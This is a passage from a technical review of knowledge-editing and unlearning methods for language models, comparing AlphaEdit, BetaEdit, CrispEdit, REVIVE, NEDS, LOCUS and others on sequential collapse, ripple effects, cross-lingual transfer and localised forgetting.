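The two studies also tested very different numbers of edits. Yang and colleagues made about 1,000 edits in batches of 100, so the weights changed only ten times, and they kept the history term throughout. At that scale, a sensible regulariser was enough. Liu and colleagues edited one fact at a time. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 97.3% of edits after 300 updates but on none after 5,000. Their test is also stricter, because it counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice. A broken model scores near 0% on this test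 and about 50% on the original one. So the experiments at 1,000 edits don't show that regularisation is enough for longer series.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, filled in part of the range between them. They used the official code, batches of 100 and the original two-answer test. At 2,000 edits, they closely reproduced the published efficacy, generalisation and specificity. They then continued to 10,000 edits, with these results for efficacy:

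| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real. The low figure at 5,000 edits is probably the wrong one. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-J at 5,000 edits on their stricter test. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaEdit to 10,000 edits in batches of 100. GPT-J still gave the new answer to 86.8% of reworded prompts, close to the 89.7% in the reproduction.

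The studies agree that the method eventually fails on Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, collapsed completely after 8,000 edits. In the reproduction, its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over 10,000 edits, and its BoolQ score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. BoolQ supplies the passage needed to answer each question, so the model must have lost more than stored facts. Its ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

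Suresh and Hariharan found that the edited models wrote incoherent text much earlier, at 2,000 edits, even where the probability scores matched those in the original paper. They traced part of the problem to a fault in the official text-generation code, but replacing that code didn't fully solve it. They couldn't determine whether the remaining incoherence came from the editing or from another fault.

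### Protecting earlier edits

Liu and colleagues propose a repair called BetaEdit. It restores MEMIT's penalty on changes to the preserved facts, because the projector lets some of those changes through. It also adds the keys of past edits to the matrix used to compute the projector, and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits. The comparison below shows efficacy on CounterFact with one edit at a time. All three methods include a history term.

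| Method | Llama-3-8B, 5,000 edits | Llama-3-8B, 10,000 edits | GPT-J, 5,000 edits | GPT-J, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0% | 73.2% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

BetaEdit was the only method that kept Llama-3-8B working after 10,000 edits. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general ability, was then 57.4, compared with 60.1 after 300 edits. But it answered questions about subjects similar to the edited ones correctly only 10.2% of the time, less than half the 21.8% it managed before editing.

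MEMIT does much better here than in the original AlphaEdit comparison, possibly because of the history term. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, and efficacy was 95.6% with the term and zero without it. They also proved that the term makes the total weight change smaller if the individual updates don't work against one another. Doubling MEMIT's penalty, or replacing the past keys with random ones, also slowed the growth of the total change but made the edits less successful. The benefit therefore depends on protecting the directions that earlier edits used.

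The evidence for the projector is less clear. When Liu and colleagues kept the penalty and the history term but never updated the projector, efficacy on Llama-3-8B was zero after 5,000 edits, compared with 87.1% for MEMIT, which has no projector. The fixed projector may therefore have lowered efficacy, although differences in penalty strength could also explain the result. Adding an up-to-date projector to MEMIT kept it working through 10,000 edits.

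Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, update the projector after every batch. They find the directions $Q_t$ that the new keys occupy within the remaining space and subtract them:

$$P_t=P_{t-1}-Q_tQ_t^{\top}$$

This takes less computation than recomputing the projector from all the keys, and Lyu and colleagues report editing up to 3.5 times as fast as existing methods. It also avoids a problem with AlphaEdit's history penalty, which grows as edits accumulate and makes new facts harder to write.

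However, updating the projector after an edit with an independent key leaves one fewer direction for future edits. A layer with 14,336 dimensions could exactly protect at most that many independent keys, even if it held no other knowledge, and would then have no room for another edit. In practice, cutoffs postpone this limit by allowing some leakage.

### Protecting sensitive weights and directions

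AlphaEdit uses only a layer's inputs to determine what to protect. It protects a direction if many keys have a large component along it, whether or not changes there affect the model's predictions. CrispEdit and the method of Yang and colleagues use the loss instead.

FisherEdit drops the projector and gives every weight its own penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2,\qquad F_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^2$$

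The Fisher value $F_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient for a weight over $N=1{,}000$ MMLU questions. The penalty is larger for changes to weights that strongly affect the predictions on these questions. It is a simplified form of curvature because it ignores interactions between weights.

FisherEdit's gains over AlphaEdit are small. In the main run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, specificity rose from 73.3% to 75.7% and generalisation from 90.2% to 90.9%. Over three runs with the edits in different orders, the advantage in specificity almost disappeared (73.9% against 73.8%), while generalisation was 2.5 points higher. FisherEdit preserved some general abilities better, including writing code, and needed 18 minutes of preparation, compared with nearly 11 hours for AlphaEdit. But Yang and colleagues stopped at about 1,000 edits, well before AlphaEdit fails.

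*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) also uses projection but bases it on curvature, estimated with K-FAC. It trains the model on the new facts by gradient descent and removes the high-curvature components from each gradient. The edit can then change a layer's output as long as the change barely affects predictions on ordinary text.

Ikram and colleagues prove that the true null space of the keys always lies inside the space of zero curvature. A weight change that doesn't affect a layer's outputs can't affect the loss, but a change that does affect the outputs may also leave the loss flat. They conclude that AlphaEdit is too restrictive. Their proof concerns the exact null space, while AlphaEdit uses a much looser approximation, so the proof is compatible with the finding that AlphaEdit's projector blocks almost nothing. They also observe that the cutoff has to be loose for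 edits to succeed, and that this reduces general ability.

The CrispEdit paper tested 3,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A second language model judged the edited model's written answers, a more demanding test than comparing two probabilities. One version of CrispEdit makes all the edits at once, and the other makes them in successive batches.

| Method | Edits, asked as questions | Edits, bare prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
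|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 1.2% | 0.3% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.6% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9% | 50.5% | 47.4% | 37.5% |
| CrispEdit, all together | 79.4% | 38.4% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| CrispEdit, in batches | 66.5% | 39.1% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

AlphaEdit halved the model's score on school mathematics, although none of the edits involved mathematics. CrispEdit preserved the score, but its edits were weaker on bare prompts, where AlphaEdit scored 11 to 12 points higher. The same pattern appeared on WikiBigEdit, a set of real changes to Wikipedia's data, where AlphaEdit scored 73.9% and CrispEdit in batches scored 40.8%. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, CrispEdit in batches did better on both kinds of prompt. Curvature therefore identifies what general abilities need better than keys do, but using it hasn't removed the trade-off between preserving those abilities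 and changing the model's answers.

### When sequential editing collapses

Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and GLUE scores held up for the first ten rounds, then fell quickly, and by the last round the model had almost completely failed. They compared the singular value decompositions of the weight matrices before and after editing. During the collapse, the directions with the largest singular values rotated until they were nearly orthogonal to the original ones.

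To test whether these directions matter, they added random changes of equal size to different groups of components in the original model. Changes to the strongest components sharply lowered the GLUE scores, while changes to the weakest had little effect, so the direction of a change matters as well as its size. But the rotation they observed may partly result from the size of the edits. In GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the norm of one weight matrix from 106 to 20,947. When the accumulated edits are that much larger than the original matrix, they will dominate the strongest directions of the edited matrix, whatever direction the edits take.

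Their repair, REVIVE, removes every part of an update that involves the strongest input or output directions of the original matrix. With REVIVE, the norm in GPT-J reached only 163. After 10,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT had an efficacy of 95.6% with REVIVE, against 62.3% without it. Across the editors they tested, models with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their GLUE performance.

The clearest evidence that overlapping keys cause the collapse comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues changed only the token at which they read the key. This is normally the last token of the subject, which differs from fact to fact. They also tried the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", so the keys of unrelated facts overlap heavily. Between 300 and 2,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, with the history term in both cases, efficacy fell from 96.8% to 95.6% with subject keys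 and from 54.7% to zero with prompt keys.

The number of edits a model can take also depends on its architecture. GPT-J tolerated more edits than Llama-3-8B in several of these studies. In the reproduction, AlphaEdit hardly worked on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma-2 fails because it rescales the output of each feed-forward block, so a change in the value no longer has a proportional effect. For Phi-3, they suspect a mismatch between its merged weight matrices and the code. They didn't test either explanation by changing the architecture.

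Real updates often concern the same person or country several times. This is one of the hardest cases for editing, but the standard benchmarks, CounterFact and ZsRE, mostly use a different subject for each edit. In a prompt such as "Paris has a population of", the subject comes before the relation, so the key for "Paris" is the same as in a prompt about the city's mayor. No projector can separate two facts that share a key. Liu and colleagues report that their method doesn't work well for several edits to one subject or for long prompts that mention several subjects.

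## Why a change must reach related facts, and when it reaches the wrong ones

Gradient projection and null-space editing both treat any effect on a protected fact as damage. But a method that protected every other fact would fail at its task. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also change its answer about the currency of his country. An erased fact also shouldn't come back when someone rewords the question or approaches it in two steps. Training covers only a few wordings, so the change has to reach the others through shared weights.

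The first-order formula shows what an editor needs. Let $u_x$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the new answer, "Syria", and $u_y$ the gradient for an answer to some other question. The edit makes the other answer more likely if $u_x\cdot u_y$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. This inner product should be

- positive for "Arabic" as the language he speaks,
- negative for "Syria" after the words "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of",
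- zero for his mother's name.

Logic determines which sign is right, but the actual sign depends on how the model happens to store the facts.

### Six tests of what an edit should change

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. A ripple effect, in their sense, is the set of further facts that must change once an edit is true. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of the six tests check that the change spreads:

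- **Logical generalisation:** Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling.
- **Composition with the new object:** the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- **Composition with another subject:** the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe, because Prince founded it.
- **Aliases:** the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson".

The other two check that it stops. Tyka Nelson must remain Prince's sister, and his mother must stay the same.

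Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five language models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models did better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors. A baseline that left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt scored best.

A model can apply logic to a fact in its prompt much more easily than to one stored in its weights. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning taught a model facts in one direction, from A to B. When asked for A given B, the model was right 1% of the time, but it was always right when the same facts were in the prompt. Training on some of the reversed facts then helped it reverse others it had only memorised. The model had to learn the link between a fact and its reverse, even though the reverse follows trivially.

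### Gradient similarity and its failures

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a quantity that predicts when an edit will spread. Their measure, GradSim, compares the gradients of two facts before the edit. If $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and answer for the fact to be edited, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ those for a related fact, then

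$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, and measured success on related facts in several ways, such as the rise in the log-probability of the correct new answer. The correlation between GradSim and these measures reached 0.85. The data points formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attributed to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation by itself, so GradSim may be much worse at ranking facts within each cluster.

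They then examined three kinds of failure, starting with negation. After the citizenship edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The likelihoods of the plain and negated statements rose almost in proportion, and their gradients were very similar.

In the second case, called over-ripple, the model also gives the new answer to other questions. For example, it may answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. The edit's gradient was much closer to the gradient for this wrong answer than to the gradient for the correct one, "Arabic".

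The third failure occurs between languages. In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, edits made in one language mostly failed in the other, and GradSim was close to zero.

In their abstract, Qin and colleagues associate all three failures with very low GradSim. That fits the third failure and the missing "Arabic" in the second, but negation fails because the gradients are similar when logically they should oppose each other. A high GradSim therefore predicts that two answers will move together, whether or not they should.

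GradSim also showed no significant correlation with changes to facts that should stay fixed. Qin and colleagues take this to confirm that the measure is specific to facts that ought to change. It's a serious weakness for someone trying to prevent damage, because a low score didn't mean a fact was safe. Qin and colleagues also say that they found a correlation and haven't shown a cause.

### Predicting unwanted changes

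Later work did find a relation between GradSim and changes to facts that should stay fixed. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested five editors on three models, using 1,000 pairs, each with an edited fact and a control fact. GradSim had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.69 with the size of the unintended change. The results may differ because Baser and colleagues measured change in either direction, while Qin and colleagues measured it with its sign, so that rises and falls could cancel.

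The paper's own measure, CLaRE, did better, at 0.70 to 0.92. It needs no gradients and is the cosine similarity between two facts' activations at the last token of the subject, in the last of the layers thought to store facts. CLaRE may work because an update for one fact shifts a layer's output for another in proportion to the overlap of their inputs. Gradient similarity also depends on the other fact's error signal, so it can miss a large change in the layer's output that doesn't immediately affect one particular answer.

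The reported correlations are probably somewhat high, because Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation. For Llama-3, a second table also gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what appears to be the same quantity reported as 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results. Even these lower values are above GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47.

The activations also linked facts with no obvious connection. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. A list of protected facts about only the edited subject would miss most of the linked facts.

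### Edits that don't cross between languages

A fact means the same thing in German as in English, so translation is a good test of whether an edit applies to a fact's meaning or only to its wording. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* reports on editing Llama-3.1-8B in English with AlphaEdit. Efficacy on CounterFact was 97.0% in English and 89.6% in German, but only 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu.

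Two things can go wrong. Let $r_1$ be the change in value that the English edit makes, and $r_2$ the change that an edit made directly in the other language would make. The English edit delivers $p\,r_1$ to the other language's key, where $p$ is the key-overlap coefficient from the previous section. Split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$ and a part at right angles to it, $r_2=\gamma r_1+r_\perp$. The squared shortfall, relative to the size of the English change, is then

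$$\frac{\|r_2-p\,r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}=(\gamma-p)^2+\frac{\|r_\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

More key overlap can reduce only the first term. For German at layer 20, the averages are $p=0.212$, $\gamma=0.470$ and $\|r_\perp\|/\|r_1\|=0.913$. The first term is therefore about 0.07 and the second about 0.83. Even if the whole English change reached the German key, it would point mostly in the wrong direction.

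The researchers checked this by training the model to give translated facts similar activations, then editing it with ROME.

| Language | Key overlap $p$ | Right-angle part | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.913 → 0.861 | 72.6% → 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.901 → 0.952 | 49.6% → 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.882 → 0.941 | 46.7% → 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.966 → 0.960 | 33.6% → 39.5% |

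Key overlap rose greatly, while efficacy rose in two languages, barely moved in Hindi and fell in German. The training also lowered scores on XNLI, a test of language understanding, by 4 to 8 points. By the formula, the best value of $p$ is $\gamma$, and the training pushed $p$ well past it in all four languages. This overshoot may explain part of the German decline, but it can't fully explain it, because efficacy in Urdu improved even though $p$ overshot there too.

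The researchers also could not predict the missing part from the English edit. Three kinds of predictor, given only $r_1$, explained less than 4% of the variation in $r_2$.

### Planning an edit together with its consequences

If the weights don't encode which facts should change, an editor can supply that information. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, first measured both kinds of error in GPT-J. Averaged over five editors, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. AlphaEdit correctly changed more facts than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%) but also corrupted more (71.2% against 65.9%). But GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to find related facts, correctly changed the most and corrupted the fewest.

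Edits spread most to related facts whose keys were moderately similar to the edited fact's key. Spread could fall when the keys were very similar but the required answers differed. Corruption of protected facts increased steadily as their keys became more similar to the edited fact's key. These patterns are also correlational.

Their method, joint neighbourhood optimisation (JNO), starts from two lists, one of facts that should change with the edit and one of facts that shouldn't. It chooses the new values for all the changing facts together, by minimising

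$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\|v_i-Wk_i\|^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\|v_i-v_j\|^2$$

Here $o_i$ is the new answer for fact $i$, $k_i$ is its key and $v_i$ is its planned value. The first term makes the values produce the right answers. The second term limits the size of each change, and the limit is stricter when the key is close to a protected one, as measured by $d_i$.

The third term keeps values close together when their keys are close, with a weight $s_{ij}$ that grows as the keys get closer. It is needed because one matrix produces all the values. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values 5 apart, the matrix must stretch that difference fiftyfold, and a matrix that does so will also disturb other facts.

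JNO abandons an edit if the planned values wouldn't give the right answers. Otherwise it makes the change with AlphaEdit. The table shows results for 839 edits to Llama-3-8B.

| Method | The edit itself | Logical consequences | Aliases | Subject's other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| JNO without the second term | 94.8% | 70.8% | 71.5% | 56.1% |
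| JNO without the third term | 95.0% | 61.2% | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| JNO without abandoning edits | 98.9% | 66.4% | 67.7% | 66.5% |

In the middle rows, dropping the second term mainly harmed the facts that should stay, and dropping the third mainly harmed those that should change. So an editor can control spread and containment somewhat separately, at least when someone has specified which facts should change and which should stay.

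That is a demanding condition. JNO builds its lists with logical rules and a language model, and in an audit about 90% of them were free of errors and conflicts. It also writes the related facts directly into the weights, so its success doesn't show that editing one fact updates the facts that depend on it. AlphaEdit edited the same related facts and still did worse than JNO, which suggests that planning the values together helps.

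### Erased facts that return in multi-step questions

If unlearning doesn't spread far enough to related facts, the erased fact remains accessible. A model may be unable to name an actor's nationality but still name the continent his country is on. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark of real facts from Wikidata. It trains the model only on direct questions about the fact to be erased, then tests it with reworded questions, reversed questions, and questions that need two or three steps. The facts to be retained concern the same subjects but lie more than three steps from the erased answer in the knowledge graph, so that the model can't use them to work it out.

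The table shows how much of the correct wording Llama-3-8B-Instruct still produced.

| Method | Direct | Reworded | Reversed | Multi-step | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92.6% | 89.4% | 90.4% | 88.8% | 72.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 76.5% | 72.1% | 76.4% | 84.5% | 74.6% |
| NPO | 36.5% | 40.5% | 79.1% | 59.4% | 93.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 51.3% | 53.8% | 71.1% | 65.2% | 51.4% |
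| NEDS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 69.8% |

NPO removed about 60% of the original score on direct questions, a third on multi-step questions and an eighth on reversed ones. Forgetting carried over well to new wordings but poorly to new directions of inference. The gap depends on the model, though, and in Mistral-7B NPO cut the multi-step score to 0.2%.

NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' method, adds to NPO an ordinary training loss on up to ten neighbouring facts. Its score of zero on multi-step questions looks implausibly low, because many of these questions ask for a country or a language, and a model with no knowledge of the subject would still get some right by chance. Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with complete erasure. In one test, the average probability of the correct direct answer fell only from 0.943 to 0.786. In another, on 400 questions, the model still produced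 93.8% of the correct wording.

On RWKU, NEDS lowered the forget score from 79.6 to 50.9, while NPO lowered it only to 69.7. But NEDS also lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 90.7 to 57.7, compared with 86.7 for NPO. In *GONE*, the retained facts closest to the erased ones in the model's activations were also the most damaged. Their average answer probability was 0.75, against 0.85 for the most distant quarter.

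In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues presented a benchmark covering six forms of inference, including chains of facts, process of elimination, and reasoning backwards from a false consequence to a false premise. They tested six unlearning methods on three models, with questions based on Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. The table shows what share of its original accuracy Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost on four kinds of question.

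| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Task vector subtraction | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |

For NPO and task vector subtraction, results on chains give little indication of what the other forms reveal. Elimination questions are harder to interpret because a model may find the answer without recalling the erased fact if the question rules out every other candidate. In RMU's row, the model kept most of its direct answers but lost four-fifths of its accuracy on elimination, so missing facts alone can't explain the drop. Testing the same forms of question on retained facts would help separate lost knowledge from lost reasoning.

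Qian and colleagues also found that existing recovery techniques could bring back part of the suppressed knowledge. For most unlearning methods, this was easier with multi-step questions than with direct ones. No method combined strong forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning.

Even with better erasure, a model could still infer some of the erased facts from others it retains. For example, a model that has lost a politician's nationality can infer it from the parliament she sits in. To prevent that, a developer has to erase the fact about her parliament too, which everyone else may want to keep.

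Unlearning can also be too narrow and too broad at once. *RippleBench* (2025) reports accuracy on biology questions at increasing distances from the hazardous topics in WMDP. Nearly every method lowered accuracy on nearby topics but not on distant ones. Yet accuracy fell far more on the original WMDP questions than on differently phrased questions about the same topics.

### Forgetting in one language or in all of them

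Facts taught in several languages can be used to test both whether unlearning spreads and whether it can be contained. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recent facts in ten languages, then applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time. The model was supposed to forget the facts in every language in one setting, and only in the language used for unlearning in the other. The second setting isn't a realistic deletion request, and they describe it as a stress test.

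The table shows results for the first setting, scored by overlap with the correct wording. The neighbouring facts are similar facts about a different event, such as another hurricane from the same season.

| Model | Forgotten facts, same language | Forgotten facts, other languages | Neighbouring facts, same language | Neighbouring facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
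| Retrained | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because scores were higher in the other languages than in the one used for unlearning. But on average, scores in those other languages were also below the retrained model's, so unlearning usually removed too much. The scores behind these averages varied widely depending on which language was used for unlearning and which was tested. With gradient difference, unlearning in Bengali left a score of 0.52 in English, while unlearning in English left 0.01 in Bengali.

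Forgetting spread between languages more easily than protection did. NPO kept neighbouring facts almost intact in the language of the retain questions, but the score on those facts fell by about half in the other languages. In the second setting, where the forgotten facts should have remained available in the other languages, NPO reduced the score on them there from 0.81 to 0.10.

In experiments where a model learns the facts in only one language, unlearning transfers to other languages more weakly and less evenly. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B about the TOFU authors in a single language and then made it forget some of them in another. For facts learned in Turkish, unlearning in English lowered the score by 55 points out of 99, and unlearning in Chinese by 17. For facts learned in Chinese, unlearning in English had no measurable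 effect. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) likewise reports mostly language-specific forgetting, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports asymmetric transfer in three model families.

Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the early and middle layers, where the languages share representations, had changed little. Most of the change was in later layers, which turn those representations into words. Much of the apparently forgotten knowledge was still recoverable, in several languages. An update that changed the shared layers would be more likely to remove a fact in every language, but those layers are also used for everything else the languages have in common.

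## Confining knowledge to part of the network

If two bodies of knowledge used entirely separate weights, deleting one couldn't harm the other. Engineers have tried searching a trained network for the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and updating only those, but experiments have given mixed results on whether this helps. Engineers can also steer the unwanted knowledge into reserved weights during training and delete those weights at the end. This has worked well in small models, but the developer has to decide before training what may need to be removed.

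### Updating only the responsible weights

Localised unlearning starts by scoring parts of the model for their contribution to the unwanted knowledge. The scores can come from activations on the forget set, from gradients, or from replacing a component's activations and checking whether the answer changes. Training then uses an ordinary unlearning loss but freezes everything outside the highest-scoring parts. If $S$ is the set of weights that can still move, the first-order change in the retain loss is

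$$\Delta L_r\approx-\eta\sum_{i\in S}g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i}$$

Freezing a weight removes its term from the sum, which helps if the frozen weights caused most of the conflict. But a weight that matters for the forget set may matter just as much for retained data. If the weights selected for training are the ones that conflict most, freezing the rest does very little to protect the retained data.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared three localisation methods with random selection. Each hidden unit in a feed-forward block has an output vector, which the block adds to its output in proportion to the unit's activation. Each method picked the top 10% of these vectors, and the researchers then used NPO to update only those vectors so that the model would forget 10% of the TOFU authors. They scored the results by the area under the curve of forgetting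 against retention as unlearning proceeds, so higher is better.

| Choice of vectors | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| By activation | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

The random choice did best on both models. Lee and colleagues had to adapt WAGLE, which originally selects single weights, and MemFlex, which selects adapter modules, and the changes may have weakened both methods.

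To test whether the methods had selected the wrong weights, Lee and colleagues created a case in which they knew the right ones. They fine-tuned a model on the retained authors with all its weights, then chose 10% of the output vectors at random and taught it the other authors by updating only those. They then made the model forget these other authors in two ways, once by updating the same vectors and once by updating a different random 10%. They tried four unlearning losses on two models and compared two scores for each. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. With NPO on Llama, updating the same vectors scored 0.619 and updating different ones scored 0.625.

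The wrong vectors can work because one part of a network can cancel what another part adds. In another test, Lee and colleagues trained each set of vectors to reproduce the feed-forward outputs of the model that had never seen the forgotten authors, and the wrong set matched those outputs about as well as the right one. But cancelling a fact this way leaves it in the weights, and their scores measure the model's answers immediately after unlearning, not how easily the fact would come back.

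Location seems to matter more when very few weights are allowed to change. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) paired hazardous questions from WMDP with harmless ones on the same topic. They copied each module's activations from one run to the other and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer changed. In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of modules accounted for about 58% of the total effect, and the rest was spread widely. When only a few modules could change, changing the modules identified this way usually lowered WMDP accuracy much more than changing the same number of random ones. The gap narrowed as the number of modules grew, because a larger random set is more likely to include important modules. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues found no advantage with 10% of the vectors.

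Das and Roy's complete method, LOCUS, also projects the forget gradient away from directions that matter for retained data. Qwen3-8B originally scored 62.1% on WMDP. When LOCUS could change 1% of the model's parameters, average WMDP accuracy fell to 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. When it could change 5%, accuracy fell only slightly further, to 38.8%, and the model kept 91.8% of its performance. Guessing gives 25%, so in both cases much of the hazardous knowledge was still accessible.

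### Whether the right location makes forgetting last

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that the answer depends on which components the localisation method targets. Causal tracing, the method behind ROME, finds components that strongly affect the model's output, but Guo and colleagues argue that these tend to be the ones that read a fact out and format it as an answer. They looked instead for the layers that retrieve the fact. For 1,567 athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and selected the feed-forward blocks where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply.

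Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, using the same number of trainable parameters for each localisation method. The training prompts were all sentences to complete, but when they asked about the athletes in multiple-choice form, the models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%. After edits guided by causal tracing, the classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

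Edits in the lookup layers were also harder to reverse by retraining. Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits in the lookup layers. The test distinguished between the edits only on this task. On CounterFact, none of the models relearned the facts, and when the edit covered everyone who played a given sport, the models relearned easily whichever weights had been changed.

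*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to look inside the model. It found that existing unlearning methods barely change the vectors that hold a concept, while directly removing those vectors does remove the knowledge.

Neither study could compare its localisation with the true location of the knowledge, which was unknown. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which that location is known. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let each group's texts update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set.

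The precision score is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' share shows a stronger sign of change after unlearning than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5. On email addresses in the 1B model, SimNPO suppressed the addresses well but scored only 0.515, the highest of any existing method. AlphaEdit and MemFlex were no more precise, even within the components they are designed to change.

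Boglioni and colleagues compared these with an oracle, which applies gradient difference only to the weights known to hold the forgotten data. Its precision of 0.915 follows from the design, but it also forgot as well as SimNPO and lost less general performance. To test whether the forgotten data would resurface, the researchers fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other people, then prompted it 200 times about each forgotten person. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences.

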